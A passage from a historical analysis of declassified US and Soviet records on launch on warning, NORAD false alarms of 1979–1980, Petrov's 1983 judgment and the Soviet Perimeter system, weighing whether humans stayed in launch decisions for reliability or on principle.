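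The history does not seem to explain the second phrase. The National Security Archive's editor suggests that the idea was unacceptable "probably because it reduced presidential control over the decision-making process". This is a reasonable inference, and if it is right, the objection was about political control rather than machines.

The planners thought political resistance might fade as new warning systems arrived and as the procedures for consulting the president became more "streamlined". Their list of changes also included shorter launch times, new safety rules and new crew checklists. If better warning could weaken the objection, at least part of it was about reliability. They still expected the president to take part, but more quickly.

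### The false-alarm estimates of 1969

The clearest figures come from the Nixon administration's campaign for Safeguard, a system of interceptors meant to protect American missiles. Senators William Fulbright and Albert Gore Sr., who opposed such defences, had suggested that firing the missiles on warning would protect them better. In *Talking Paper on Firing on Warning Issue*, Lynn (1969) gave Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, arguments to use on newspaper columnists.

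Lynn warned that geese or sunspots could start a war. Half of the initial reports from over-the-horizon radars, which bounce signals off the upper atmosphere, were false, and 10% were still false after ten more minutes of processing. The early-warning radar chain produced 40 to 50 false reports a year, and the new satellite "may produce one false alarm per year".

The radar percentages are worse than they look, because the Soviet Union never attacked and even the true reports must have been of other launches, such as tests. The ten minutes of extra processing would also have taken about a third of a missile's flight time.

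The satellite was a great improvement on the radar chain, but one false alarm a year is still far too many to act on alone. Combining the two would have helped. If the radars gave 45 false reports a year and the satellite gave one, each lasting ten minutes and with fully independent causes, both would be wrong at the same time about once in 580 years. In the illustrative model, that is still too often for a president to launch on warning, which requires fewer than one false alarm in 1,250 years, and far too often for automatic launch, which requires one in 45,000 years.

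In *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures*, Turner (1969) worked through false-warning rates for several systems linked together. In *Technological Feasibility of Launch-On-Warning and Flyout Under Attack* (1971), the contractor McDonnell Douglas was much more confident than Lynn's figures would justify. It called the chance of a false alarm from any one system "negligible" and the chance of matching false alarms from two different kinds of sensor "infinitesimal".

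Lynn also made an argument that did not depend on error rates. "Even with fool proof warning systems", he wrote, no president could launch without finding out as much as possible about how many missiles were coming, where they came from, where they would land, whether the attack was deliberate and what response would be most appropriate. Firing on warning would leave only "a spasm reaction".

This comes closer to the principle explanation than anything else in these papers, but only part of it would still apply if the machines improved. Better sensors and computers could answer the questions about numbers, origin and targets. Intent is harder to determine, because a deliberate launch and an accidental one can look the same in satellite data. Choosing the most appropriate response requires someone to weigh the outcomes. Lynn assumed the president would do this, and did not consider whether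 a president could make the choice beforehand.

His case for Safeguard, by contrast, was entirely about the consequences of a mistake. He was willing to have a president fire interceptors on the same imperfect warning because an interceptor launched by mistake could not reach Russia or China.

Lynn chose these talking points to persuade, and their secrecy markings show which ones he expected Kissinger to use in public. The false-alarm figures were top secret, but the paragraph about foolproof warning was unclassified. An official who privately cared most about error rates would still have needed an argument he could repeat to a journalist.

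### Vulnerable missiles and reluctant acceptance

During arms control talks in April 1970, the chief Soviet negotiator remarked that new warning systems would let a government launch its silo-based missiles before enemy missiles arrived. Gerard Smith, by then leading the American delegation, asked whether anyone should plan to fire "solely on the possibly fallible reading of signals" and said that such a plan would increase the risk of unwanted war. His objection was about reliability, and he made it to an adversary whose launch policy he hoped to influence. Privately, he accepted that Soviet uncertainty about American plans had some value as a deterrent.

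Paul Nitze, another member of the delegation, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis and said that it had always been contrary to American policy. In the same conversation, in October 1970, he said that the United States might "be forced" to adopt it if Soviet missiles became able to destroy the Minuteman force. In the illustrative model, a government that cares only about errors would shift in the same way, because a greater chance of responding too late makes a faster launch more attractive. So would a government with a principle that could be outweighed. But Nitze was talking about a president firing on warning, so his remarks don't show whether he would ever have let a machine make the decision.

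Officials who were more favorable to launch on warning usually presented it as a way to give the president more choice. Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence analyst, wrote in January 1971 that new radars would show the size, origin and targets of an attack with "absolute certainty". The president could then respond "based on his assessment of the situation", perhaps with 200 to 300 missiles aimed at military targets away from cities, instead of waiting to see what survived. Perez said he was not advocating launch on warning, but he thought the Soviet Union would be less likely to strike if it could see that the United States was able to launch that way.

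The same reasoning appeared in a National Security Council meeting in December 1975. Fred Iklé, then head of the arms control agency, called launch on warning "accident prone" and "dangerous". Kissinger answered that command arrangements could ensure that no missiles were launched without presidential authority. He was treating the president as the safeguard against accidents, the role that the reliability explanation gives to a person. Kissinger and the Pentagon's leaders mainly wanted Moscow to remain unsure whether the United States would launch on warning.

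### Objections to deciding in minutes

The Carter administration reviewed launch under attack as one way to protect missiles in silos. Its *Interim Report on the PD-18 Study Modernization of the ICBM Force* (Murray, 1978) said that a believable ability to launch under attack might strengthen deterrence, but rejected it as a substitute for making the missiles less vulnerable. A president could decide within a few minutes to retaliate, the report said, but "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

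Better sensors would not have fully met this objection, because even a president who was certain an attack was coming would have only a few minutes to choose a response. The analysts also proposed that if communications with the president failed, authority should pass quickly to another person, a "properly briefed and survivable figure".

That partly supports the principle explanation, since the analysts wanted a real decision and looked for a human replacement when the president was out of reach. However, someone could object to rushing a president solely because hurried people make mistakes, and a machine that did not make them would solve that problem. The analysts appear not to have considered such a machine, perhaps because it was unthinkable to them or because nobody in 1978 could have built it.

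Walter Slocombe, a Pentagon official, was blunter later that year in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Launch on Warning* (1978), where he called relying on launch on warning "dangerous, wrong, and ineffective". Censors removed most of the paper's text before release, but two of his arguments are still legible. He argued that people would distrust the system however much technical proof there was that it was foolproof, and that relying on it was unacceptable militarily, technically, politically and, he believed, "morally".

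Slocombe's moral objection may not be a statement of the principle explanation. He was objecting to a policy under which a president would still have given the order, and the released text does not explain what he thought was immoral. The risk of killing millions by mistake is also a moral objection, and better warning would reduce that risk. His point about public distrust is harder to classify because it would apply even to a perfect system but concerns what voters would tolerate rather than who ought to decide.

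In November 1978, Brown sent Carter a wider study of targeting, *Nuclear Targeting Policy Review*. *Nuclear Targeting Policy Review* raised concerns about accidental war and about forcing a president into a "use or lose" choice, but it recommended a launch-under-attack option that would use only land-based missiles. The Pentagon described the option as an interim measure to strengthen deterrence.

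The option to launch from under attack entered the war plan on 1 October 1979. A week later William Odom, a military aide on the White House staff, asked his superior, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to have it removed. Odom (1979) wrote in *Launch From Under Attack* that the warning system was "just not good enough" for Washington to know whether its land-based missiles were being attacked. He was more troubled by the high probability that an enemy would attack and disable the warning system. He also thought the targets were badly chosen, because many were silos that would already be empty and the explosions could destroy American warheads arriving in a later strike.

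Odom, writing privately for one reader, gave reliability and poor planning as his reasons. He did not object that launch under attack left too little room for a human decision. This makes it harder to argue that officials gave technical reasons in public while acting on a principle in private. However, an objection to hurrying the president does appear in the top-secret 1978 study.

| Source of the objection | Main reason | What it supports |
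|---|---|---|
| Truman and the National Security Council, 1948 | Civilians should control the bomb, and nobody can foresee the circumstances of a war | Neither: mostly political control |
| Planning Board, 1960 | A false warning could launch missiles that nobody could recall | Reliability |
| McNamara, about 1962 | None recorded | Unclear |
| Strategic Air Command planners, 1968 | Politically unacceptable, but perhaps less so with better warning | Unclear, partly reliability |
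| Lynn, 1969 | False reports | Reliability |
| Lynn, 1969 | A president must judge intent and choose a response even if warning is perfect | Partly principle |
| Smith and Nitze, 1970 | Signals may be wrong, especially dangerous in a crisis | Reliability |
| Pentagon analysts, 1978 | A president should not have to decide in minutes | Partly principle |
| Slocombe, 1978 | Public distrust and an unexplained moral objection | Unclear |
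| Odom, 1979 | Warning is inadequate and open to attack | Reliability |
| Odom, 1979 | Badly chosen targets | Neither |

### What changed when warning improved

These reasons can be checked against the timeline without assuming that officials were sincere. If officials kept a person in the decision only because warning was unreliable, that person's role should have shrunk as warning improved.

Warning did improve in the 1970s. Infrared satellites gave nearly 30 minutes' notice, compared with 15 from the radars, and produced far fewer false alarms. According to a White House memo from the winter of 1977–78, in the Foreign Relations of the United States series, the satellites recorded launches almost every day, which gave "a vast experience with their reliability". Those launches were good evidence that the satellites would detect an attack, but much weaker evidence about rare false alarms.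 Even seven years without a false alarm would have shown only that they happened less often than about once every two years.

The launch-under-attack option of October 1979 followed these improvements, but the president still had to decide whether to launch. The Joint Chiefs' definition of launch under attack left the order to the "National Command Authorities", meaning the president and the defense secretary. This fits the reliability explanation as well as the principle explanation, because automating the launch would require much more accurate sensors than letting a person launch on warning.

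They are also a weaker test than they appear from the dates. Blair recalled practising launch on warning about a hundred times with his missile crew between 1972 and 1974, so the forces had prepared for it years before the option appeared in the war plan. Soviet missiles were also becoming more accurate, and growing fear for the silos would have made a fast launch more attractive even if the sensors had stayed the same.

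Officials saved time in other parts of the launch process. The McDonnell Douglas analysts reported in 1971 that launch crews needed 11 minutes to receive, check and carry out an order, a delay the Air Force had set so that no crew would fire before the others were ready. According to Blair, the crews of the early 1970s needed three minutes at most. Officials had the president practise his part instead. Carter visited the Pentagon's command centre in January 1978, and Brown (1978) told him in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Brown to President Carter* that taking part in further exercises would help in "refining that decision process".

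A mid-1981 Pentagon study described an attack too fast for practice to help. In its scenario, the attack opened with missiles from Soviet submarines while American forces were already on full alert. Warheads would hit the command and communications system 3.5 minutes after the first missile broke the surface. No combination of equipment and procedures would have left enough time to assess the warning, make a decision and send the order.

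The Reagan administration tried to improve its command and communications systems, where a government comfortable with machines deciding might have automated the launch decision. Its directive on nuclear weapons stated that the United States would not "rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but should leave Soviet planners very uncertain about what would happen. This seems to fit the principle explanation, which predicts that a state will accept the risk of responding too late.

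But the reliability explanation can also account for it. In the illustrative model, people respond too late to one attack in five. If they were always too late, the threshold for automatic launch would loosen only from one false alarm in 45,000 years to one in 9,000. Nothing suggests that American warning was that reliable in 1981, and Odom had thought it inadequate even for a president to act on. The United States also had submarines at sea that could retaliate later. Automating the decision would have launched one part of the force faster, at the risk of starting a war by mistake.

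Spending on better communications had purposes beyond preserving the president's decision. The Congressional Budget Office's *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications* (1981) explained that under the new doctrine, an arsenal capable only of prompt, large-scale retaliation was no longer enough to deter the Soviet Union.

The timing test is consistent with the reliability explanation but tests it only weakly, because warning was never close to reliable enough for the two explanations to predict different decisions. The 3.5-minute case gives some support to the principle explanation. Officials had established that no human procedure would work, yet in the papers released so far, the remedies they proposed were still better ways for people to decide and communicate. Their not mentioning machines is weak evidence, though, because the machines of the day were so plainly unsuitable.

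### Gaps in the record

The declassified papers probably make American officials look more doubtful about launch on warning than they were. Burr noted in 2001 that most of them came from civilian agencies, while the 1960s and early 1970s files of the defense secretary, the Joint Chiefs and Strategic Air Command remained largely closed. More military records had been released by 2019, but the date when planners believed they could launch on warning was still secret. The few military views in the released records are more favourable to the option. At a meeting of arms control advisers in January 1971, a naval officer mentioned in passing that there were "about 20 minutes in there when the President might decide to launch on warning".

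The declassified records contain no proposal for automatic launch, but someone may still have made one. If the classified files contain such a proposal, the reason officials rejected it would be better evidence of why humans kept control than anything now available.

Officials also had reasons to shape what they wrote. In *Your Memorandum on Launch-on-Warning*, Weiss (1971) complained to a State Department colleague that the term provoked strong reactions and obscured the main points. Under President Ford, the Air Force proposed firing a test missile in response to a satellite warning, to show that the United States could do it. One official warned that this might revive "emotional responses in Congress", and the deputy defense secretary cancelled the plan. At the 1975 meeting, Brent Scowcroft, Ford's national security adviser, said that it did no harm "if we appear irrational to the Soviets".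 When officials wanted Moscow to be unsure whether they would launch on warning, their public denials and hints are not reliable evidence of what they believed.

The Soviet record is much thinner, and the National Security Archive found no definitive evidence of what role launch on warning played in Soviet policy. Soviet leaders apparently ruled it out at first because their warning systems were not good enough, which fits the reliability explanation. Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet plans once warning improved, while Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, concluded that the Soviet Union never adopted it. American intelligence reported in the late 1970s that up to 70% of Soviet land-based missiles could be ready to fire in about three minutes, but this is not evidence of who would have given the order or why.

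Soviet officials' remarks to Americans are no more conclusive. Georgy Arbatov, who headed the Soviet institute for American studies, told one of Kissinger's aides in 1969 that neither side would wait after a warning and that each would launch all the missiles in its silos. The aide doubted that this was existing doctrine. Arbatov may have been describing Soviet plans or may have been trying to convince Washington that a first strike would fail.

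## False alarms and what was changed after them

Most American false alarms went no further than telephone calls between duty officers. By 1980, the satellites and radars sent their data to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US and Canadian command in Colorado that assessed missile warnings. Some of the data also went straight to Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon's command centre and its backup. When something looked odd, officers at these four command posts held a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The last stage, a missile attack conference, would bring in the president.

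Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted these conferences for the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

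The routine conferences dealt with harmless signals or with changes to the sensors. Hart and Goldwater explained that the satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so they also picked up other sources of heat that looked like rockets.

One of the four threat assessment conferences concerned real missiles, and the other three were about false alarms. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands area as part of its training. One of them seemed able to reach an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980).

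The number of false alarms depends heavily on what counts as one. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told Carter there had been seven since 1960 and that NORAD's commander assessed his confidence as "no" each time. Lynn's 1969 talking points listed 40 to 50 false reports a year from the radar chain alone. Brzezinski was presumably counting only the more serious ones.

### The moon and an unexplained radar track

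According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, began initial operation on 1 October 1960, before its contractor had finished calibrating it. Four days later it picked up echoes from the moon, which the system flagged as a possible missile attack. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues report in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972* that NORAD and Strategic Air Command both treated the alarm as false. The system had not predicted any impact points, which it should have done for real missiles. Engineers later improved the filters that reject unwanted echoes.

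Popular accounts are more dramatic. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, describes a warning with 99.9% certainty, though he notes sources disagree about whether the officers were calm or close to panic. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports that NORAD went to its maximum alert level. Wainstein and colleagues mention neither detail in their then top-secret history for the Pentagon, so the calmer version is more likely. But they give the incident only a few sentences and don't record how long it lasted.

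Wright has better evidence for his claim that nobody considered this problem when designing the system. In 1957 the Air Force had asked for a network that would reject false alarms caused by meteors and the atmosphere. Its planners had considered these natural sources of error but overlooked the moon.

The alarm of 3 October 1979 also came from a single radar. At four in the morning, the Pentagon's command centre connected Odom to a conference call. One of three West Coast radars had reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described hearing NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" and wondering how to use the four or five minutes that remained.

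The rules required the duty officer to start a higher-level call with Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered it but held off because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Departing from the rules was sensible, although the officer still relied on another radar and a clock to make that decision.

Nobody seems to have established the cause for certain. Two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that a falling Soviet space object now looked less likely to be the cause, and that the software should have been able to tell such an object from a missile. Hart and Goldwater later named a falling rocket body as the cause without mentioning any doubt. Odom described an existing plan to replace the old radar with a newer type, but no repair.

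### False data inside NORAD's computers

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack that included more than 200 submarine missiles. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that NORAD was testing software on its warning computers when simulated attack data "was inexplicably transferred" to the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. Newspapers reported instead that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, and Lin's example follows that version. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for software tests, but the request failed for lack of funds.

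The alarm escalated to a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. In the report that Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*, Brown told Carter that officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had spotted anomalies within a minute, because they received some data directly from the sensors. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no attack. According to Brown, the conference dismissed the threat in less than six minutes and no nuclear forces went on higher alert.

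Other accounts are hard to reconcile with Brown's. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their planes. According to a summary of records linked to the Foreign Relations of the United States series, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles. If that is right, people at NORAD were still misjudging the alarm after the matter was, by Brown's account, settled. Brown was the official responsible for the system and had reason to present the episode favourably.

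In the best-known story about this alarm, told by Robert Gates, a former member of the National Security Council staff, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning and eventually reported 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. The story is usually dated to November 1979, but it would also fit 3 June 1980, when an alarm began at 2:26 a.m. Washington time.

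Brown responded to the November alarm by forbidding anyone to connect a test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. NORAD also got a separate test facility, which began limited operation in September 1980.

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the alarms of 1980. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a report of a real attack, with zeros in place of the missile counts. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so the people there could not see the false numbers they were sending out.

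*False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), Brown's 7 June report to Carter, describes three incidents. The first, on 28 May, lasted six seconds. On 3 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles and then 200, and within two minutes the command had ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Ten minutes later the Pentagon's display also showed 200 missiles, and soon afterwards it showed 220 land-based missiles as having already landed. Officers there had good evidence that this was false, since the Pentagon had not been hit.

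Hart and Goldwater list three clues that convinced the command posts the alert was false: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. Brown (1980) writes in *False Missile Alerts* that officers recognised the error within two or three minutes. Formally closing the incident took much longer, and the threat assessment conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

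On 6 June the fault returned while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the cause. Software that NORAD had installed to catch the error missed it, and the bomber crews started their engines again. That alert lasted 17 minutes.

In August, the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980) attributed the alarms to the circuit failure, weak error checking in the software and the NORAD staff's inability to see their outgoing messages. Fixing any one of these beforehand would have prevented or shortened the alarms. The computer system contained 552 circuit boards similar to the one that had failed, so Brown focused on catching errors rather than eliminating bad parts.

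NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software while engineers added stronger error-detection codes to the main one. They also installed alarms that sounded at NORAD whenever it sent out an attack warning, and changed the routine messages so they no longer looked like attack reports filled with zeros. The command posts kept a telephone line open at all times. This would allow a faster "override" of false computer warnings, according to a Pentagon paper attached to Brzezinski (1980), *Missile Warning Incident*.

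The rules for bombers changed too. Strategic Air Command had been starting engines on any indication of attack. According to *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980), the command would now wait until NORAD reported medium or high confidence, or until data came directly from the sensors.

### What Petrov decided in 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Real missiles would have landed within perhaps 20 minutes. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, chose not to pass the warning on as a real attack. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* gives the usual account, which is that sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm and that Petrov reasoned a real American attack would be much larger.

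The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) goes further, claiming that only a doubting officer stopped the Soviet Union from launching its missiles. The article is about a declassified American report on the war scare, but this claim is in the article's own words and is not a quotation from the report.

Petrov's job was to judge the satellite warning and report to his superiors. He had no authority to launch anything, so he was not refusing to start a nuclear war. If he had reported the warning as real, other people would still have had to believe him and order a response, and Soviet ground radars might have shown them within minutes that no missiles were coming. Blair and Podvig disagree about whether the Soviet Union had adopted launch on warning, which partly determines how close such a report would have come to causing a launch. Petrov's judgment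 was still important because it kept a false warning from going to a nervous leadership as if it were genuine.

Brookings argues from Petrov's case that a machine trained on the doctrine of the day might have launched. But it also says that a different officer would probably have misread the five missiles, perhaps as an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership. If so, the outcome depended on who happened to be on duty, which makes the case weak evidence for human judgment in general. Petrov's main reason would also have been easy to program, as a rule that treats warnings of very small attacks as probable errors. An enemy who learned of the rule could exploit it with a small attack, but a person who always reasoned as Petrov did would have the same weakness.

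Soviet engineers reportedly added a cross-check against a satellite in a different orbit, but no source cited here documents Soviet repairs the way Brown's reports document American ones.

### How people caught errors and caused them

In the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, people caught the errors mostly by checking other machines. A simple program could have done the same by reporting an attack only after a second sensor confirmed it. With direct access to sensor data, such a program would have rejected all three false alarms that reached a threat assessment conference.

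This limits Lin's argument that an AI would have been fooled in November 1979. An AI that relied on NORAD's display would have been fooled, but one that also checked the direct feeds would have found that the satellites and radars had detected no attack. Its designers would have needed to know that the display and the feeds could differ. In June 1980, NORAD's staff assumed that the other command posts were seeing the same data they were, and a machine built by people who shared that assumption might have made the same mistake.

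On 3 June, people noticed that the numbers made no sense as an attack, and they could telephone one another to compare screens. They didn't need to have anticipated this particular fault, and their response would have been harder to program in advance.

The people involved also made mistakes. In November 1979, NORAD was running tests on a live warning system because nobody had paid for a separate test system. On 3 June 1980, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, and Budura notes that the Atlantic Command wrongly reported signs of submarine missiles. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, wrote after the November alarm that the "complacency" about handling such incidents disturbed him.

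Repeated false alarms could also make people worse at recognising a real attack. Brown told Carter he was determined that false alarms should not "cause a real alarm to be ignored". Hart and Goldwater noticed an "air of confusion" on 3 June even after officers had decided that the data was wrong, and asked whether the same people could have coped with a real attack that began with stray data. In the illustrative model, worse recognition raises *m*, the chance that people respond too late, which makes a machine more attractive. Brown and the senators looked for better procedures and training instead.

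### Why the catch rate is unknown

People dismissed all five of these alarms before anyone launched a missile. Even if the five were a fair sample, this would not show that people are very reliable. Someone who catches 55% of false alarms has about a 5% chance of catching five in a row, so the true rate could be much lower than the 90% in the illustrative model. Petrov's decision is only one of these successes, and by itself it gives almost no information about the rate.

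The known false alarms are not a fair sample, because one that had led to a nuclear war might have left nobody to write about it. The sample also excludes alarms that were never made public. The public did not learn of the incident of 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published Brown's report in 2012. *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a Department of Defense memo on the June alarms, came out only in January 2025, with parts still withheld. Some incidents may never appear in any file. NORAD officials told Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of this before June 1980.

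The famous cases can also make people look worse than they were, because those cases went unusually far. Officers dismissed many other signals so quickly that nobody outside the system heard of them. Conference counts are a better guide. In 18 months, officers held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America, and none led to a missile attack conference. But many of those threats may have been easy to dismiss, and no war was under way at the time.

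Scott Sagan, a political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that some of the false alarms could have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis. Officers would then have had less reason to doubt their screens. A crisis would also have made them think an attack more likely before the alarm sounded, as in the earlier example using Bayes' rule.

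The record of false alarms is least informative about the errors that matter most in choosing between a person and a good machine. In the model, some false alarms would lead the machine to act, and *h* is the share of these that a person would stop. A machine that waited for satellites and radars to agree would not have acted on any of the American alarms described here, because the two kinds of sensor were never wrong at the same time. Estimating *h* for that machine would require cases in which both were wrong at once.

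None of the American alarms led to a missile attack conference either, so no president had to decide whether to launch in response to one of them. The alarms tested people's ability to assess a warning, but not how a leader who believed the warning would have decided.

### What the repairs imply for the two explanations

Brown's reports are some of the clearest evidence for the reliability explanation. On 13 June 1980 he told Carter that the Pentagon had made "human safeguards" an integral part of the warning system because its automated parts would sometimes mislead, and that he was confident these safeguards would "catch all false-alerts no matter how they are generated". He was suggesting answers to public questions, so he had reason to sound certain, but he had made much the same argument to Carter in a secret report six days earlier. In that report he wrote that the incidents "weaken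 further my confidence in the computer system" and that he had taken steps to reinforce the human safeguards immediately.

Hart and Goldwater treated people in the same way, concluding that the system as a whole had worked because "the human part correctly evaluated" the false data. They also wrote that the United States depended on computers but was not controlled by them. That sounds more like a principle, but their reason was again that trained people could judge what the data meant.

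The changes after June 1980 also fit the reliability explanation. Officials trusted the computers less, so they gave people more to do, with the open telephone line and the new rule for starting bomber engines. If people's role had depended only on a principle, a broken chip would not have been a reason to expand it. However, these changes all concerned the assessment of warnings. A government could add human checks to that assessment for practical reasons and still hold that a person should make the launch decision, however reliable the computers were.

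Bartholomew (1980), in the State Department memo *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, assured the secretary of state that the computer had only a "burglar alarm function" and played no direct part in decisions to retaliate. The memo describes how the government had separated warning from those decisions, but doesn't explain why.

The repairs improved the Pentagon's machines, but nobody in these papers then proposed removing the person. This is at most weak evidence for the principle explanation, because a government that cared only about errors would also have kept people in place after these repairs. Three false alarms had reached a threat assessment conference in 18 months, or about two a year, which is far too many for automatic launch in the illustrative model. Requiring sensors to agree would have lowered the rate a great deal, but nobody knew by how much. Brown and a team of outside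 computer experts both thought such a large and complex system was unlikely ever to be completely free of failures.

In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, written after the June alarms, Odom proposed an outside investigation and less reliance on fast warning. He wanted forces that could ride out a very large attack, so that the president could respond at a time of his choosing, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". The principle explanation predicts that a state will give its leader time in this way. But in the illustrative model, riding out the attack is also the best choice for a state that cares only about errors and has poor warning, and Odom thought US warning was poor.

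## Launch systems that delegated authority to officers or machines

Forces that can ride out an attack, as Odom wanted, are no use if nobody is left to order a response. An enemy might kill the leadership or cut its communications within minutes. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom each prepared for this by choosing in advance who, or what, would give the order. Their arrangements would take effect only after nuclear weapons had exploded or contact with the government had ended, so they did not depend on accurate radar or satellite warning of missiles in flight.

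### Soviet doubts about retaliation

Soviet planners had good reason to fear they could not retaliate. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) reports interviews with former Soviet officials, including Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had headed the missile forces' committee on science and technology. Kalashnikov calculated that after a full-scale attack the Soviet Union could launch only 2% of its missiles. A research institute of the missile forces put the figure at 10%. Communications were a large part of the problem, since a single military cable linked Moscow to the Far East. Kalashnikov also believed that Western forces detected and tracked Soviet submarines as soon as they reached open water, which made them a less reliable means of retaliation than American submarines.

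General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the chiefs of the General Staff, the top military command, thought a tenth of the arsenal would be enough to do unacceptable damage. By that standard, the higher estimate was barely adequate and the lower one was too low. In the illustrative model, a state in this position has a high *m*, the chance that people respond too late, so it has more to gain from automation than a state whose submarines are safe at sea.

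The first remedy was the command missile, a rocket that carries a radio transmitter and broadcasts launch orders to other missiles as it flies over them. Soviet engineers put these rockets in silos much stronger than ordinary ones, and they were probably in service by the mid-to-late 1970s. The United States had a similar system. A command missile can deliver orders when cables are broken, but a person or a machine still has to launch it.

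### How Perimeter works

Perimeter was designed to launch the command missiles when Moscow could not. The clearest public description is in Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, a magazine article that draws mainly on Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped build the system. It came into service in 1985, by this account, and works as follows:

1. In a crisis, a high official switches the system on. At other times it lies nearly dormant.
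2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil by measuring ground shaking, radiation and air pressure. Other accounts add flashes of light.
3. If the sensors detect explosions, the system checks whether it still has a working link to the General Staff's war room.
4. If a link still works and no further signs of attack appear for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down. Its designers assumed that in this case surviving officials could order a response themselves.
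5. If the links are dead, launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
6. If the people in the bunker choose to launch, the command missiles take off and send orders to whatever weapons have survived.

The Soviet Union tested the radio chain on 13 November 1984. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, explains that American intelligence saw only two missiles fired 40 minutes apart. The General Staff had sent an activation message to a radio station near Moscow, which passed a launch order to a command missile at a test site. That missile relayed the order to another in Kazakhstan, which flew to Kamchatka in the Soviet Far East. The test showed that an order could travel this way, but it provided much less evidence of how the sensors or the people in the bunker would have performed in a war.

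Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that Perimeter was also meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. After American Pershing II missiles arrived in West Germany in 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and the first impact. A leader who was unsure about a warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if he died. If the warning turned out to be false, caused by a flock of geese for example, Perimeter would not launch anything.

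That design makes sense because explosions are much easier to confirm than distant launches. It is less certain that Soviet leaders would have relied on it. Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, told Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, 1995) that the basic Soviet posture was to strike first in a crisis, because well-informed leaders did not believe that their forces could survive an attack and respond effectively. Perimeter could reassure a leader only if he expected enough missiles to survive.

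### Conflicting accounts of the final step

The witnesses disagree about whether a person still had to act after somebody switched the system on, the detail that matters most for the two explanations.

| Witness | Final step | Did the Soviet Union deploy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, 1992 | Sensors launch the command missiles, and nobody pushes a button | Yes, but it is off except in a crisis |
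| Danilevich, 1992 | An explosion leads to the launch of a command missile | First says yes, then says the automatic idea was dropped |
| Kataev, 1993 | Sensors launch the command missiles after a leader removes a block | Yes, by the early 1980s |
| Surikov, 1993 | Sensors launch the command missiles | No, the military rejected it |
| Blair, 1993 | Machinery forms and sends the order, while a small team carries out mechanical procedures | Yes |
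| Yarynich, 2009 | Duty officers decide whether to launch | Yes, from 1985 |

Surikov's account conflicts most sharply with that of General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been in charge of control systems for the missile forces and told an American interviewer that the automatic system existed. Surikov said that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger. He presented it to the head of his institute, Iurii Mozzhorin, and to Oleg Baklanov, the Communist Party secretary responsible for military industry, and both approved it. By his account, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev then rejected it on Korobushin's advice, and the trigger "was never realized".

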